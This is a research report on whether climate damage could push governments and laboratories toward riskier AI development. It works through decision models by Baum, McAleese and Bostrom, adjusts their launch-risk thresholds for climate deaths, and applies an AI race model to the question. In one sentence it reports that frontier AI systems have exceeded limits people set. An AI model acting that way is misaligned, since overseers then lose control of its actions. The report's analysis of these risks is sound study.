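# Could climate change push societies toward dangerous risk-taking with artificial intelligence?

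## The claim and what would have to be true

Climate change is the long-term warming of the planet that people cause, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas, and the heatwaves, floods, droughts and rising seas that result. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human thought, such as writing, programming, forecasting or steering machines. Most research treats the dangers of the two separately, but they could be connected. If floods and failed harvests make a society poorer or more hostile to its neighbours, it might take risks with AI that it would otherwise refuse. For example, its government might approve a system without the year of testing it would normally require, and its companies might build AI faster without voters objecting.

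No published study seems to test directly whether climate change pushes societies toward dangerous risk-taking with artificial intelligence. The evidence is all indirect and comes from subjects as different as decision theory and the history of genetically modified crops.

In this report, *climate-driven disruption* means harm to lives, food, water, homes, budgets or political order that climate change causes or makes worse. *Risk-taking with AI* means building more capable systems faster, deploying systems with less testing, or weakening rules and oversight, in a way that raises the chance of serious harm. The last condition excludes, for example, a weather office that adopts an AI flood forecast because of climate change and checks it against its old forecasts for two winters.

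The better-known worry about AI and climate is that AI makes climate change worse, because data centres use electricity and water. That could be true even if the claim about risk-taking is false, and vice versa. AI's energy use matters here only where it changes decisions about AI risk, for instance if a strained power grid delays a new data centre.

### Climate change as a risk factor

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord also uses the term *existential risk factor*. A risk factor may pose no existential risk of its own, but it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond to one (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, 2022). The usual example is a war between great powers,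 which might leave most of humanity alive but could push the countries fighting it to develop or use weapons that would kill most people.

The concept fits this question because the claim requires only that climate change make the danger from AI more likely or harder to handle, not that climate change kill everyone or even come close.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that present-day AI could be a risk factor, making other catastrophes more likely by feeding arms races or degrading public information. In the claim about risk-taking, climate change is the risk factor and AI is the danger.

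Even a small effect could matter if Ord's estimates are right. He puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000, and the chance for unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) at about 1 in 10 over the coming century. On those figures, climate change would only have to raise the AI risk from 10% to 10.1% to add as much danger indirectly as it does directly. This calculation rests on one philosopher's guesses and is not evidence that the effect exists. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, finds Ord's estimate unconvincing, partly because what counts as humanity's "potential" depends on one's values.

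Kemp's objection weakens the claim about AI less than it might seem to. In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) want researchers to stop asking whether climate change "is" an existential risk and to ask what it contributes to the overall level of risk, alongside many other drivers. The AI claim concerns one such contribution. Beard and Kemp also write about *response risks*, dangers that come from the reaction to a threat and can be worse than the threat. Their main example is solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight. A hasty turn to AI would also be a response risk, though they do not make that argument.

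### Five links

For climate change to raise the danger from AI in this way, all of the following have to hold:

1. Climate harm grows.
2. The harm puts pressure on people who make decisions.
3. The pressure makes those people accept more risk than they otherwise would.
4. The change in their attitude reaches decisions about AI.
5. Those decisions lead to real danger.

Climate harm is almost certainly growing. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, puts the average temperature for January to September 2026 at about 1.47 °C above the 1850–1900 level in its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). The EU's Copernicus service expects 1.56 to 1.61 °C for the whole year, according to Down To Earth's *World records hottest October in 2026* (2026). That estimate includes the last months of the year, when a very strong El Niño, a periodic release of heat from the Pacific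 Ocean, is adding warmth. Long-term warming, which smooths out such years, is roughly 1.4 °C, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). The UN Environment Programme projects that warming could reach 2.8 °C by 2100 on current policies, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Climate Action Tracker, an independent group, projects 2.7 °C in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

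The death toll is less certain than the temperatures. Qazinform's *2026 set to rank among 4 warmest years on record, WMO says* (2026) reports WMO's preliminary estimate that heatwaves, droughts and wildfires caused more than 30,000 excess deaths in Europe in 2026, while Climate Action Tracker gives more than 50,000 for the summer. A glacier collapse and flash floods in Nepal killed over 1,300 people in August.

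It is much less clear whether such harm affects the people who make decisions about AI. Kemp describes the Mayan city-state of Caracol, which came through one drought with few signs of breakdown but fell into a lasting crisis during another of similar severity. The largest difference seems to have been that war and inequality had already weakened the city before the second drought. Beard and Kemp similarly argue that 3 °C of warming could be manageable in a world of cooperation and trusted institutions, but catastrophic in one with conflict, polarisation and mass-produced autonomous weapons. On this view, the same flood could lead to panic in one country and a competent relief effort in another.

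Geography weakens this link further. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI, while the worst climate harm falls largely elsewhere. When the emissions report came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "those least responsible are suffering first and worst", as NDTV quotes him. A family in Nepal that lost its house has no say over how long a laboratory in California tests a model. The deaths in Europe show that rich countries suffer too, but the people in charge would also have to see the harm as a climate problem or at least feel pressure from it. NDTV notes that US President Donald Trump has called climate change a hoax. A ruined harvest or a bankrupt insurer could still put pressure on him even if he doesn't accept the cause, but he is unlikely to speed up AI in order to save the climate.

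The third link assumes that pressure makes people take more risks, but it could do the opposite. People who have just lost a great deal might gamble to get it back, or they might want to avoid further surprises. Both reactions fit common sense. If disasters mostly make people cautious, climate change would reduce risk-taking with AI, and the effects later in the chain would also be reversed.

Even if climate change makes people bolder, that boldness would still have to affect decisions about AI. Someone who buys more lottery tickets after a cyclone has accepted more risk, but it doesn't follow that a ministry will buy software less cautiously. The behaviour would have to carry over from private life to institutions, where committees, lawyers and budgets limit how much people's moods affect decisions.

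The outcome also has to be dangerous. An untested chatbot that gives flood victims the wrong office hours is a nuisance, but an untested system that runs a dam could kill thousands. If the more pessimistic researchers are right, a new frontier model (one of the most capable at its time) that its developer rushed out could do far more harm. So evidence about small, local systems supports a much more modest claim than evidence about frontier models does.

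A sceptic might accept the first link and give each of the other four a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The whole chain then has about a 24% chance of holding. The 70% is invented, and the calculation is a little unfair because links two to five are matters of degree and pressure can lead to risk-taking by more than one route. But it shows how a story can sound plausible at each step and still be more likely false than true.

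### How the pressure could work

The most obvious route is direct damage. If a storm destroys a control room or a drought empties a reservoir, officials with only days to act might use whatever AI is available, probably with less testing. If the emergency lasts, the rules on AI could also weaken. Beard and Kemp warn of a "Stomp Reflex", the abuse of emergency powers in ways that shield those at the top from scrutiny, and a government could suspend rules on AI along with other checks.

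Climate change could also act less directly, through rivalry and conflict. If climate damage made states more hostile to one another, each might rush to develop military and commercial AI for fear that another would get there first. This would mainly speed up development, and it could happen even if the racing countries suffered little climate damage themselves. For example, a fight over water between two weak states could start such a race if it drew in two strong ones.

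A third kind of pressure is the belief that only AI can solve the climate problem. This belief could influence even a well-funded laboratory that is sheltered from the effects of climate change. Someone who thinks the alternative to advanced AI is a ruined planet will see every month of extra safety testing as a month of avoidable damage. The risk researcher Seth Baum uses the term "great downside dilemma" for the general choice between using a technology that could fail catastrophically and enduring hardship without it. The belief can have this effect even if it is false, but it has to be sincere, because a company that already wants to move fast has an incentive to cite climate change whether or not it is a real motive.

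The three forms of risk-taking also differ in how easy they are to observe. A change in the law is public, and a cancelled trial usually leaves a document. Faster development is the hardest to attribute to climate change, because AI development is already fast and no one can observe how fast it would have been otherwise.

### Why AI looks risky anyway

By 2026, frontier AI systems can write software and carry out long computer tasks with limited supervision. Developers have disclosed incidents in which systems exceeded limits people had set, and some developers have held back work or releases over safety concerns. A good deal of risk-taking with AI is therefore already happening, and climate change isn't needed to explain it.

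Competition is the first alternative explanation for risk-taking with AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued in 2022 that a growing sense of an arms race between technological superpowers could discourage safety precautions, and that a race between a state and a large company could also lead to corner-cutting. A second explanation is profit, since they point out that companies' goals often diverge from those of the wider society. A third is cost-cutting, as when a firm replaces forty claims assessors with a model and skips the audit to save the auditor's fee. Firms were cutting costs long before climate change became a concern.

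Evidence for the claim has to show something that these three do not already explain. A rise in both warming and AI risk is not enough, because many things have risen together since 2020.

### Recognising an early sign

If the claim is right, small cases should turn up before large ones. An *early sign* is a case that passes three tests:

- Climate pressure was present.
- Someone shortened or dropped a normal check on AI.
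- No other cause explains this better.

Without the first test, every careless use of AI would count. The second excludes careful uses, such as the weather office with its two winters of comparison. Without it, any of the many AI tools in disaster zones would look like evidence. The third guards against coincidence. It is the hardest to pass because it requires knowing what would have happened without the climate pressure, and the best evidence for that usually comes from a similar place or firm that didn't face it.

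Here is an invented case that meets the conditions. A country requires dam operators to run any automatic control system alongside human staff for six months before the system may open a gate by itself. A flood of a kind that warming has made more common wrecks a control room and kills several of the staff. Within a week, the ministry cancels the trial and hands the gates to an AI system, citing the flood as the reason in its order. The trial was already funded, and the vendor had not asked for early approval. A neighbouring region that stayed dry installs the same system and completes the six-month trial.

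The ministry may have been right. It had no staff and more rain was coming, so an untested system might have been better than none. An early sign is evidence that climate pressure led someone to accept more risk from AI, whether or not the risk was worth taking.

In an invented case that fails, an insurer in a region with severe wildfires lets an AI model settle claims without the audit the insurer used to require. The fires were real and the audit is gone, so the case passes two tests. But that spring the insurer also dropped the audit for car insurance in places that had no fires, and a plan from two years earlier lists the salaries it expected to save. Cost-cutting explains the decision better than the fires do.

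That example would change if the fires had drained the insurer's reserves and the cost-cutting plan had come afterwards. Cost-cutting would then be how the climate pressure took effect, rather than a competing explanation. The timing and a comparison with unburnt regions distinguish the two possibilities, and a case that lacks both should remain in doubt.

The tests are strict and will miss some cases. If a finance ministry loses a little revenue to every bad harvest and employs half as many inspectors after ten years, there is no single decision to examine. Slow pressure like this might matter more than any flood, so a lack of early signs would count only modestly against the claim. A single clear case would also be modest evidence, since a dam in one province is very different from the frontier laboratories, which make the decisions with the largest consequences and where it is least obvious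 how climate damage would have an effect.

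## Decision models: when a worse climate makes AI risk look worth taking

When refusing a gamble becomes worse, a person can accept more risk than usual without panicking or miscalculating. This is the simplest reason to expect climate damage to affect decisions about AI. Several writers have built models of this idea that weigh the risk of launching very advanced AI against the downsides of doing without it.

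Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, makes the argument most directly. He asks readers whether they would play Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, for a million dollars, and guesses that most would refuse. Then he asks them to imagine being broke, with a chronic illness they can't afford to treat and perhaps few years left. The gun is just as dangerous, but the player has less to lose and could gain more from the money.

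An example that is not Baum's shows how much this matters. Someone who cares only about their number of good years, and has 40 ahead, should play only if winning would give them more than 48, because a five-in-six chance of 48 averages 40 good years. With only six good years left, the same person should play for anything above 7.2.

Baum then replaces the player with human civilisation and calls this the great downside dilemma. He thinks people have already faced it at least twice. In 1945, during a world war, American physicists tested the first atomic bomb despite a slight worry that it would ignite the atmosphere. In 1974, astronomers at Arecibo in Puerto Rico sent a radio message towards a distant star cluster without knowing whether a reply from aliens would be good or bad for humanity. That was a calm year, so people evidently take such risks even without hardship.

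Baum's main future example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. He imagines a time when global warming is doing great harm, major countries are close to nuclear war and poverty is widespread. Other remedies have turned out to be unsafe or undesirable, including solar geoengineering, which he treats as a parallel dilemma. Launching an AGI that might kill everyone could then start to look attractive. Baum adds that either launching it or enduring the hardship might be the right choice, depending on the odds. If an AGI had a 50% chance of killing everyone but humanity had a 60% chance of dying out without it, launching it would be the safer option.

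He concludes that cutting greenhouse gas emissions is one way to reduce the risk from AGI, because people in less desperate circumstances have less reason to gamble on it. Warming is only one of the problems in his scenario, though, and he doesn't estimate how much it contributes. He also says the merits of this approach depend on how AGI would come about. If it grows out of ordinary commercial computing, humanity may never make a single decision to launch it.

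### The cost of waiting

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses numerical estimates to address a closely related question, whether humanity would be safer overall if it built superhuman AI sooner or later. He distinguishes *state risk*, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in its present condition, from *transition risk*, which he calls step risk. This is a one-off danger from a change, such as launching a superhuman AI. If such an AI worked as intended, it could protect people from most state risks, so each year without it adds a little danger. But each year of delay also gives researchers more time to make the AI safe.

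McAleese guesses that a superhuman AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower the chance by about one percentage point. For the other dangers he uses Ord's estimates, which are about 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 each for natural disasters and natural pandemics. Together these come to roughly 0.003% a year, about a third of it from climate change. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it adds. McAleese thinks humanity could wait a thousand years if these dangers were the only reason to hurry.

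A year's delay would still be worthwhile unless the existential risk from climate change reached about 1% a year, a thousand times Ord's figure. The assumption about safety research is weaker. McAleese admits that a steady fall in AI risk of one percentage point a year is a guess, and getting from 2% to 1% seems unlikely to be as easy as getting from 50% to 49%.

A rule from a 2021 model by Binder, which Nick Bostrom summarises in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), handles this better. Under this rule, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety equals the yearly background risk. If waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch by 3% of its current value, while humanity has a 1% chance of dying out during that year, humanity should wait. Once another year would improve that chance of success by only 1%, waiting no longer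 helps.

We can estimate how much climate change matters by combining this rule with McAleese's inputs. The figures below assume that safety research removes 2% of the *remaining* AI risk each year, which matches his one percentage point a year at the start and then slows down. Neither McAleese nor Binder calculated these figures.

| Existential risk from climate change, per century | AI risk at which to launch | Wait, starting from a 50% risk |
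|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Ord's estimate) | 0.15% | about 290 years |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | about 220 years |
| 1 in 10 | 4.9% | about 115 years |

As Baum predicted, a more dangerous climate justifies an earlier and riskier launch. But even if climate change were a hundred times as likely to destroy humanity as Ord thinks, people following the rule would still wait more than a century and accept a risk of about 5%. Someone who used Ord's estimate would have no good reason to hurry because of climate change.

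A single country could reach a very different answer, because its government might care mostly about its own survival, and many things that could destroy a state would leave humanity intact. Suppose a government believed it had a 1% chance of collapse each year, from flooding, war or both, and used that number instead of the risk to humanity. Under the same rule, it would launch at an AI risk of 33%, endangering everyone else to save itself. Climate change could plausibly put a weak, low-lying state in that much danger, but such states do not build frontier AI. The argument would apply to the United States or China only if climate damage, directly or through conflict, threatened the survival of their governments.

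McAleese finds a stronger case for hurrying, though it has little to do with the climate. Other new technologies also carry transition risks, and superhuman AI could help people through those transitions if it came first and worked well. Using Ord's estimates again, he puts the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other dangers people might create at about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If these other risks are higher than the AI risk or are growing, McAleese thinks speeding up AI might reduce the total risk.

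He expects climate change to matter mainly through its indirect effects. Severe damage could make countries less able to cooperate on slowing AI down and leave people "desperate to try anything that might solve the problem". This is very close to the claim that climate change could push societies toward dangerous risk-taking with AI, but he makes the remark in his conclusions and does not include it in his calculation.

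### Bostrom's model

McAleese's comparison leaves out most of the harm that climate change does. A heatwave that kills 50,000 people barely changes the chance of human extinction, so it barely changes his totals. Bostrom's model is better suited to finding an effect, because it measures the length and quality of life that people now alive can expect.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient today, but the disease will kill them eventually. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play goes home safe. But Baum's sick and penniless player is already in a position quite close to the patient's. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that a successful superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths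 by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

The simplest version of the model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Let *m* be the yearly death rate and *q* the quality of life, with 0 for the world before superintelligence and 1 for the world after a successful launch. If the death rate stays constant, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so the quality-adjusted years a person can expect without a launch are *q*₀/*m*₀. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* gives them (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. The launch gives the larger number if

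*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁)/(*q*₁ · *m*₀)

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If quality of life stays the same, someone who wanted only to maximise their expected years of life should accept up to about a 97% chance (1 − 40/1,400) that the launch kills everyone. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, this threshold would be 33.3%.

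When quality doesn't change, the threshold is the share of the death rate that superintelligence would remove, which is 97% in the first case and a third in the second.

Of course, people could also launch later. Bostrom's more elaborate model assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the real system to study: 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, then 5% and eventually 2%. It discounts the future at 3% a year, treats life after a successful launch as twice as good as life now, and gives somewhat less weight to each additional year of a long life. He then doubles the death rate that people face once AGI becomes available, from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20 a year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best pauses before launch for two of its eight scenarios:

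| Initial AI risk | AGI available now: normal death rate | AGI available now: doubled | AGI in five years: normal death rate | AGI in five years: doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 3.6 months | no pause |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 9.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
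| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 5.0 years | 1.3 years |

The figures 1.3 and 6.3 years recur because safety research slows sharply at those points. A higher death rate often doesn't justify launching before the fast progress ends, which is why the row for 50% doesn't change.

A more dangerous world shortens the pause in most of the other cases, sometimes by years, though Bostrom calls the effect fairly modest. He has in mind dangers from AI that falls just short of AGI, such as new bioweapons and drone swarms, rather than climate change. Doubling the death rate in his model adds 2,500 deaths a year for every 100,000 people. The next step is to compare this with the number of extra deaths climate change might cause.

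### Adding the climate to the formula

In *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, Carleton, Jina and colleagues (2020) used records from 40 countries to estimate how heat and cold affect death rates, then projected the results across the world. In a scenario of very high emissions, they expect climate change to cause about 73 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people by the end of the century. The middle half of their estimates runs from 6 to 101. This is after subtracting deaths that milder winters would prevent and allowing for people adapting, such as by buying air conditioning. It doesn't include deaths from storms.

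A second estimate is lower. Health Policy Watch's *Climate Change Could Become Leading Global Risk Factor for Health* describes a study that projected 4.6 million excess deaths a year by the end of the century if emissions continue as usual. In a population of 10 billion, that would be 46 per 100,000.

The following table applies Bostrom's formula to climate change, which neither Bostrom nor Carleton and colleagues did. It adds the 73 deaths per 100,000 from Carleton and colleagues to Bostrom's 2,500, and also shows an invented case in which climate damage makes life 10% worse.

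| Change | Threshold if AI extends life to 1,400 years | Threshold if AI extends life to 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| No climate damage | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 73 extra deaths per 100,000, all of which AI prevents | 97.2% | 35.2% |
| 73 extra deaths per 100,000, none of which AI prevents | 94.4% | 32.4% |
| Life now 10% worse, and AI undoes the damage | 97.4% | 40.0% |
| 73 extra deaths and life 10% worse, and AI fixes both | 97.5% | 41.7% |

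In the 1,400-year case, climate change makes almost no difference, because a person who believes Bostrom's most optimistic assumptions should already be willing to accept enormous risks to escape ageing and disease.

In the 60-year case, climate deaths raise the acceptable risk by about two percentage points. That increase matters because the risk is of everyone dying, but it is small compared with the disagreement among experts about how dangerous AI is. The 10% fall in quality of life has more than three times the effect. Deaths alone would raise the acceptable risk to 40% only if climate change killed about 278 extra people per 100,000 each year, nearly four times the central estimate.

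If climate change gives people a rational reason to take more risk with AI, the reason is probably lost homes, poverty and insecurity more than deaths from heat. This fits Baum's scenario, in which people are miserable and have no hope of improvement. But the 10% is invented, and I know of no way to derive such a number from climate projections, because people's wellbeing might fall by more or less than their society's income does.

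Bostrom summarises a related argument by the economists Hall and Jones that as societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and extra years of life matter relatively more. They therefore spend a growing share of their income on staying alive. By the same logic, a society made poorer by climate damage would have less reason to pay for safety. Jones later applied similar reasoning to AI. *The AI Dilemma*, a summary for non-economists, describes a model in which society switches on an AI that speeds up growth but carries a yearly risk of extinction, and decides in advance how long to run it. According to Bostrom, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A poorer society should probably run the AI for longer, though how much longer would depend on how much income it had lost.

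The threshold also depends on the emissions scenario. The 73 deaths come from a future with about 4.5 °C of warming, well above the 2.7 or 2.8 °C that recent projections give for current policies. The Climate Impact Lab's summary of *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* also covers a scenario with 2.4 °C of warming. In that scenario the total burden, which includes the cost of adapting as well as deaths, is about 84% smaller, falling from the equivalent of 85 deaths per 100,000 to about 14. With 14 extra deaths, the threshold in the 60-year case is 33.7%. Baum is therefore right that cutting emissions would make a gamble on AI less attractive, but the effect on deaths from heat and cold changes the threshold by only a percentage point or two.

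The harm is also very uneven. In the high-emissions scenario, the summary gives about 107 extra deaths per 100,000 in low-income countries by 2099. High-income countries have about 25 fewer deaths per 100,000, because their winters become milder and they can afford to protect themselves from the heat. In the 60-year case, this raises the threshold to 36.1% in low-income countries and lowers it to 32.7% in high-income ones. Most of the leading AI laboratories are in the United States, where, on temperature deaths alone, a warmer climate gives the average person slightly less reason to take risks with AI.

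Two simplifications bias these results in opposite directions. Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right life expectancy, but 170,000 deaths a day add up to only about 0.75% of the world's population each year. Seventy-three extra deaths per 100,000 people a year are therefore about 3% of the model's death rate but about 10% of the real one. Raising the model's death rate by 10% instead of 3% would move the threshold in the 60-year case to 39.4%, a much larger change. But extreme temperatures mostly kill people over 64, who lose fewer years than the average person, so the model overstates the effect of those deaths. The estimate of about two points could be too low or too high, and a war or famine that warming helped to cause could make it far too low.

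### Would AI fix the climate?

In the third row of the table, climate change kills more people and superintelligence does nothing about it. The acceptable risk then falls, because the long life expected after the launch becomes shorter. In the 1,400-year case, the threshold drops from 97.1% to 94.4%.

Climate deaths raise the threshold only if superintelligence prevents a larger share of them than of deaths in general. It would have to prevent more than a third of them in the 60-year case and more than 97% in the 1,400-year case. Similarly, if a successful launch left people with the same 10% loss in quality of life, the loss would cancel out and the threshold would not change.

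Very capable AI could plausibly prevent most of the deaths without cooling the planet. Carleton and colleagues find that heat kills fewer people where incomes are higher and where people are used to hot weather. According to the Climate Impact Lab's summary, the projected burden in 2100 is equivalent to 85 deaths per 100,000, but it would be 221 if the projection ignored both income growth and adaptation. An AI that made poor countries much richer could save many lives through better housing and cheap cooling.

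The rest of the damage is harder to undo. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and rebuilding a flooded city takes materials, workers and political agreement as well as good ideas. A superintelligence might overcome these obstacles, but the models assume a successful launch and leave out how long the repairs would take.

The decision models also compare AI with a world in which people do little else about climate change. Cutting emissions removes much of the harm without risking extinction. A government that sincerely wanted superhuman AI for the sake of the climate would have to explain why it couldn't cut emissions first, which is cheaper and safer. Baum's scenario deals with this by assuming that everything else has failed, a strong assumption that doesn't hold in 2026.

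### Whose lives count

Bostrom explicitly counts only people who are alive now, and leaves for later work the question of what would be best if future generations counted too. The restriction makes the loss from extinction much smaller, because it includes only the few decades that people now alive each had left, and not the lives of everyone who would have come afterwards. Bostrom notes that his own earlier work found that very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. If future people count, the results look more like McAleese's, in which the climate gives almost no reason to hurry.

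The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly to the paper in *Full speed ahead!* He thinks the restriction to living people lets Bostrom spread a reckless recommendation while disowning it. He also objects that Bostrom measures how well off people would be and mostly ignores what they want. For example, Häggström cares about future generations, but the model gives that no weight. He guesses that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030.

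Häggström has no survey to support this guess, but the 97% figure does depend on an odd view of what people value, in which a life of 1,400 years is exactly 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom says that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and his adjustments for this have a large effect. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the 97% threshold falls to about 44%, and adding the 73 climate deaths raises it only to about 45%. This is consistent with his results, in which a person with this discount rate and no hope of further safety progress should launch at a 20% risk but never at 50%.

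Häggström also finds consent missing. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The people with the strongest reason to gamble, however, are not the ones who would decide. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best launch date forward. Climate change will make more people poor and sick, so a laboratory or government could claim to be hurrying on their behalf without asking them. Some AI executives already make a similar argument.

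Bostrom does not offer his results as policy advice. He points out that no one controls the timing of AI and that attempts to change it could backfire. Häggström still worries that policymakers will take the results literally.

### What is rational and what people do

Each of these models describes what a careful person with particular aims and beliefs should choose, and none predicts what people will do. As the climate gets worse, real officials, executives and voters might take more risks without good reason, or not take them when they should.

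The models also have a single decision-maker who compares the whole benefit with the whole risk. In practice, several companies and governments make many smaller decisions about AI. Each gets the profit or military advantage from moving quickly while everyone shares the danger, so a company may accept a risk that would be irrational for humanity to take.

The models are still useful for judging whether a reaction is proportionate. The higher of the two estimates for Europe in 2026 is more than 50,000 deaths in one summer, or about 7 per 100,000 Europeans. That would raise the threshold in the 60-year case from 33.3% to 33.5%. If a European government abandoned most of its AI testing rules after such a summer, the deaths alone could not justify the change under Bostrom's formula. The explanation would have to be something the formula leaves out, such as fear or an industry that already wanted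 the rules gone.

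## Rivalry models and the evidence on climate and conflict

Climate harm could lead states to take risks with AI by making them more hostile to each other, even if no government expected AI to repair the climate. A simple mathematical model describes how hostile competitors come to skip safety work. A large body of research on climate and armed conflict bears on the earlier step, from climate harm to worse relations, but most of it concerns civil conflict in poorer countries.

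### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

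A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team doesn't mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

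Suppose two laboratories have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know these numbers, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, it would score 0.1. The other laboratory could beat that by cutting its safety to just under 0.5, which would give it an almost 50% chance of a success worth 1. If it stayed behind, there would be an 80% chance that the leader succeeds, which it values at 0.5, for an expected value of only 0.4. So it would cut its safety and overtake the leader.

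To stay in front, the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.6, where overtaking stops being worthwhile. The other laboratory could then win only by cutting its safety until it had a 30% chance of success, and staying behind is worth the same to it (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). The leader wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

If enmity rises to 1, the second laboratory gains nothing by staying behind, however careful the leader is, so it will overtake if it has any chance of success. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where its rival could pass it only by dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster is then 70%, though neither laboratory has become more or less capable. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can maintain complete safety.

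The table gives the chance of disaster, averaged over two laboratories' possible capabilities, under three assumptions about what the laboratories know. The figures are calculated from the paper's formulas with μ set to 1.

| Enmity | Both capabilities known to both | Each knows only its own | Neither knows any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23% | 47% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 56% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 62% | 33% |
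| 1 | 67% | 67% | 50% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's ability. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't see that it is behind or that a rival is close. Its best safety level is then μ/(*e* · *n*), where *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams, so two laboratories with a μ of 1 take no risks until enmity passes 0.5. Worse relations between states would presumably mean more secrecy, which might reduce the danger a little. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and the result in the last column holds only if teams don't know even their own ability.

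More competitors usually increase the risk. With five laboratories and an enmity of 0.5, the three risks become 67%, 72% and 60%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The importance of capability, μ, depends mainly on the technology, so climate change would hardly affect how much a team gains by skimping on safety. Climate harm could affect enmity, though, and it could also change who is ahead and by how much. Damage to one competitor can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on which one it hits. In the example with an enmity of 0.5, a flood that set the leader back by 0.1 would shrink its lead to 0.2 and raise the chance of disaster from 40% to 60%. The same flood in the other country would widen the lead to 0.4 and lower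 the chance to 20%.

Extra enmity also adds less risk when enmity is already high. When both laboratories know both capabilities, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about three percentage points to the risk, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds about two. If the leading countries already care a great deal about losing (executives and officials speak of a race with China), climate change would add less to the risk. Armstrong and colleagues, however, leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

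The model assumes that teams choose a safety level once and all have the same enmity. Because of these simplifications, and because there is no way to measure enmity between real laboratories, the percentages are only useful for comparing cases. The teams represent AI developers, which are mostly companies. Hostility between two countries over a river would have little effect on a contest between two American companies, which compete for customers and staff. To affect how companies build AI, it would have to lead governments to push their own companies to hurry or excuse them from safety rules.

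### What the research on climate and conflict found

The most useful summary of the evidence is *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019), which brought together political scientists, economists, geographers and environmental scientists who had reached different conclusions in their earlier work. Each expert gave a full-day interview, and the group then met for two days to discuss the answers. *Directions for Research on Climate and Conflict* (Mach, Adger and colleagues, 2020) reports the experts' best estimates, which were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of organised armed conflict within countries over the past century.

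All of the experts thought climate had played some part, but that other causes mattered much more. *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* identifies low socioeconomic development and weak states as two of the main ones. The experts also expected the influence of climate to grow. Stanford's *Does climate change cause armed conflict?* reports that they put the chance of a substantial increase in conflict risk at 13% with 2 °C of warming and 26% with 4 °C, the latter more than five times the present influence. Linear interpolation gives about 18% at 2.7 °C, roughly where current policies lead. An 18% chance of a substantial increase in conflict risk does not mean 18% more wars.

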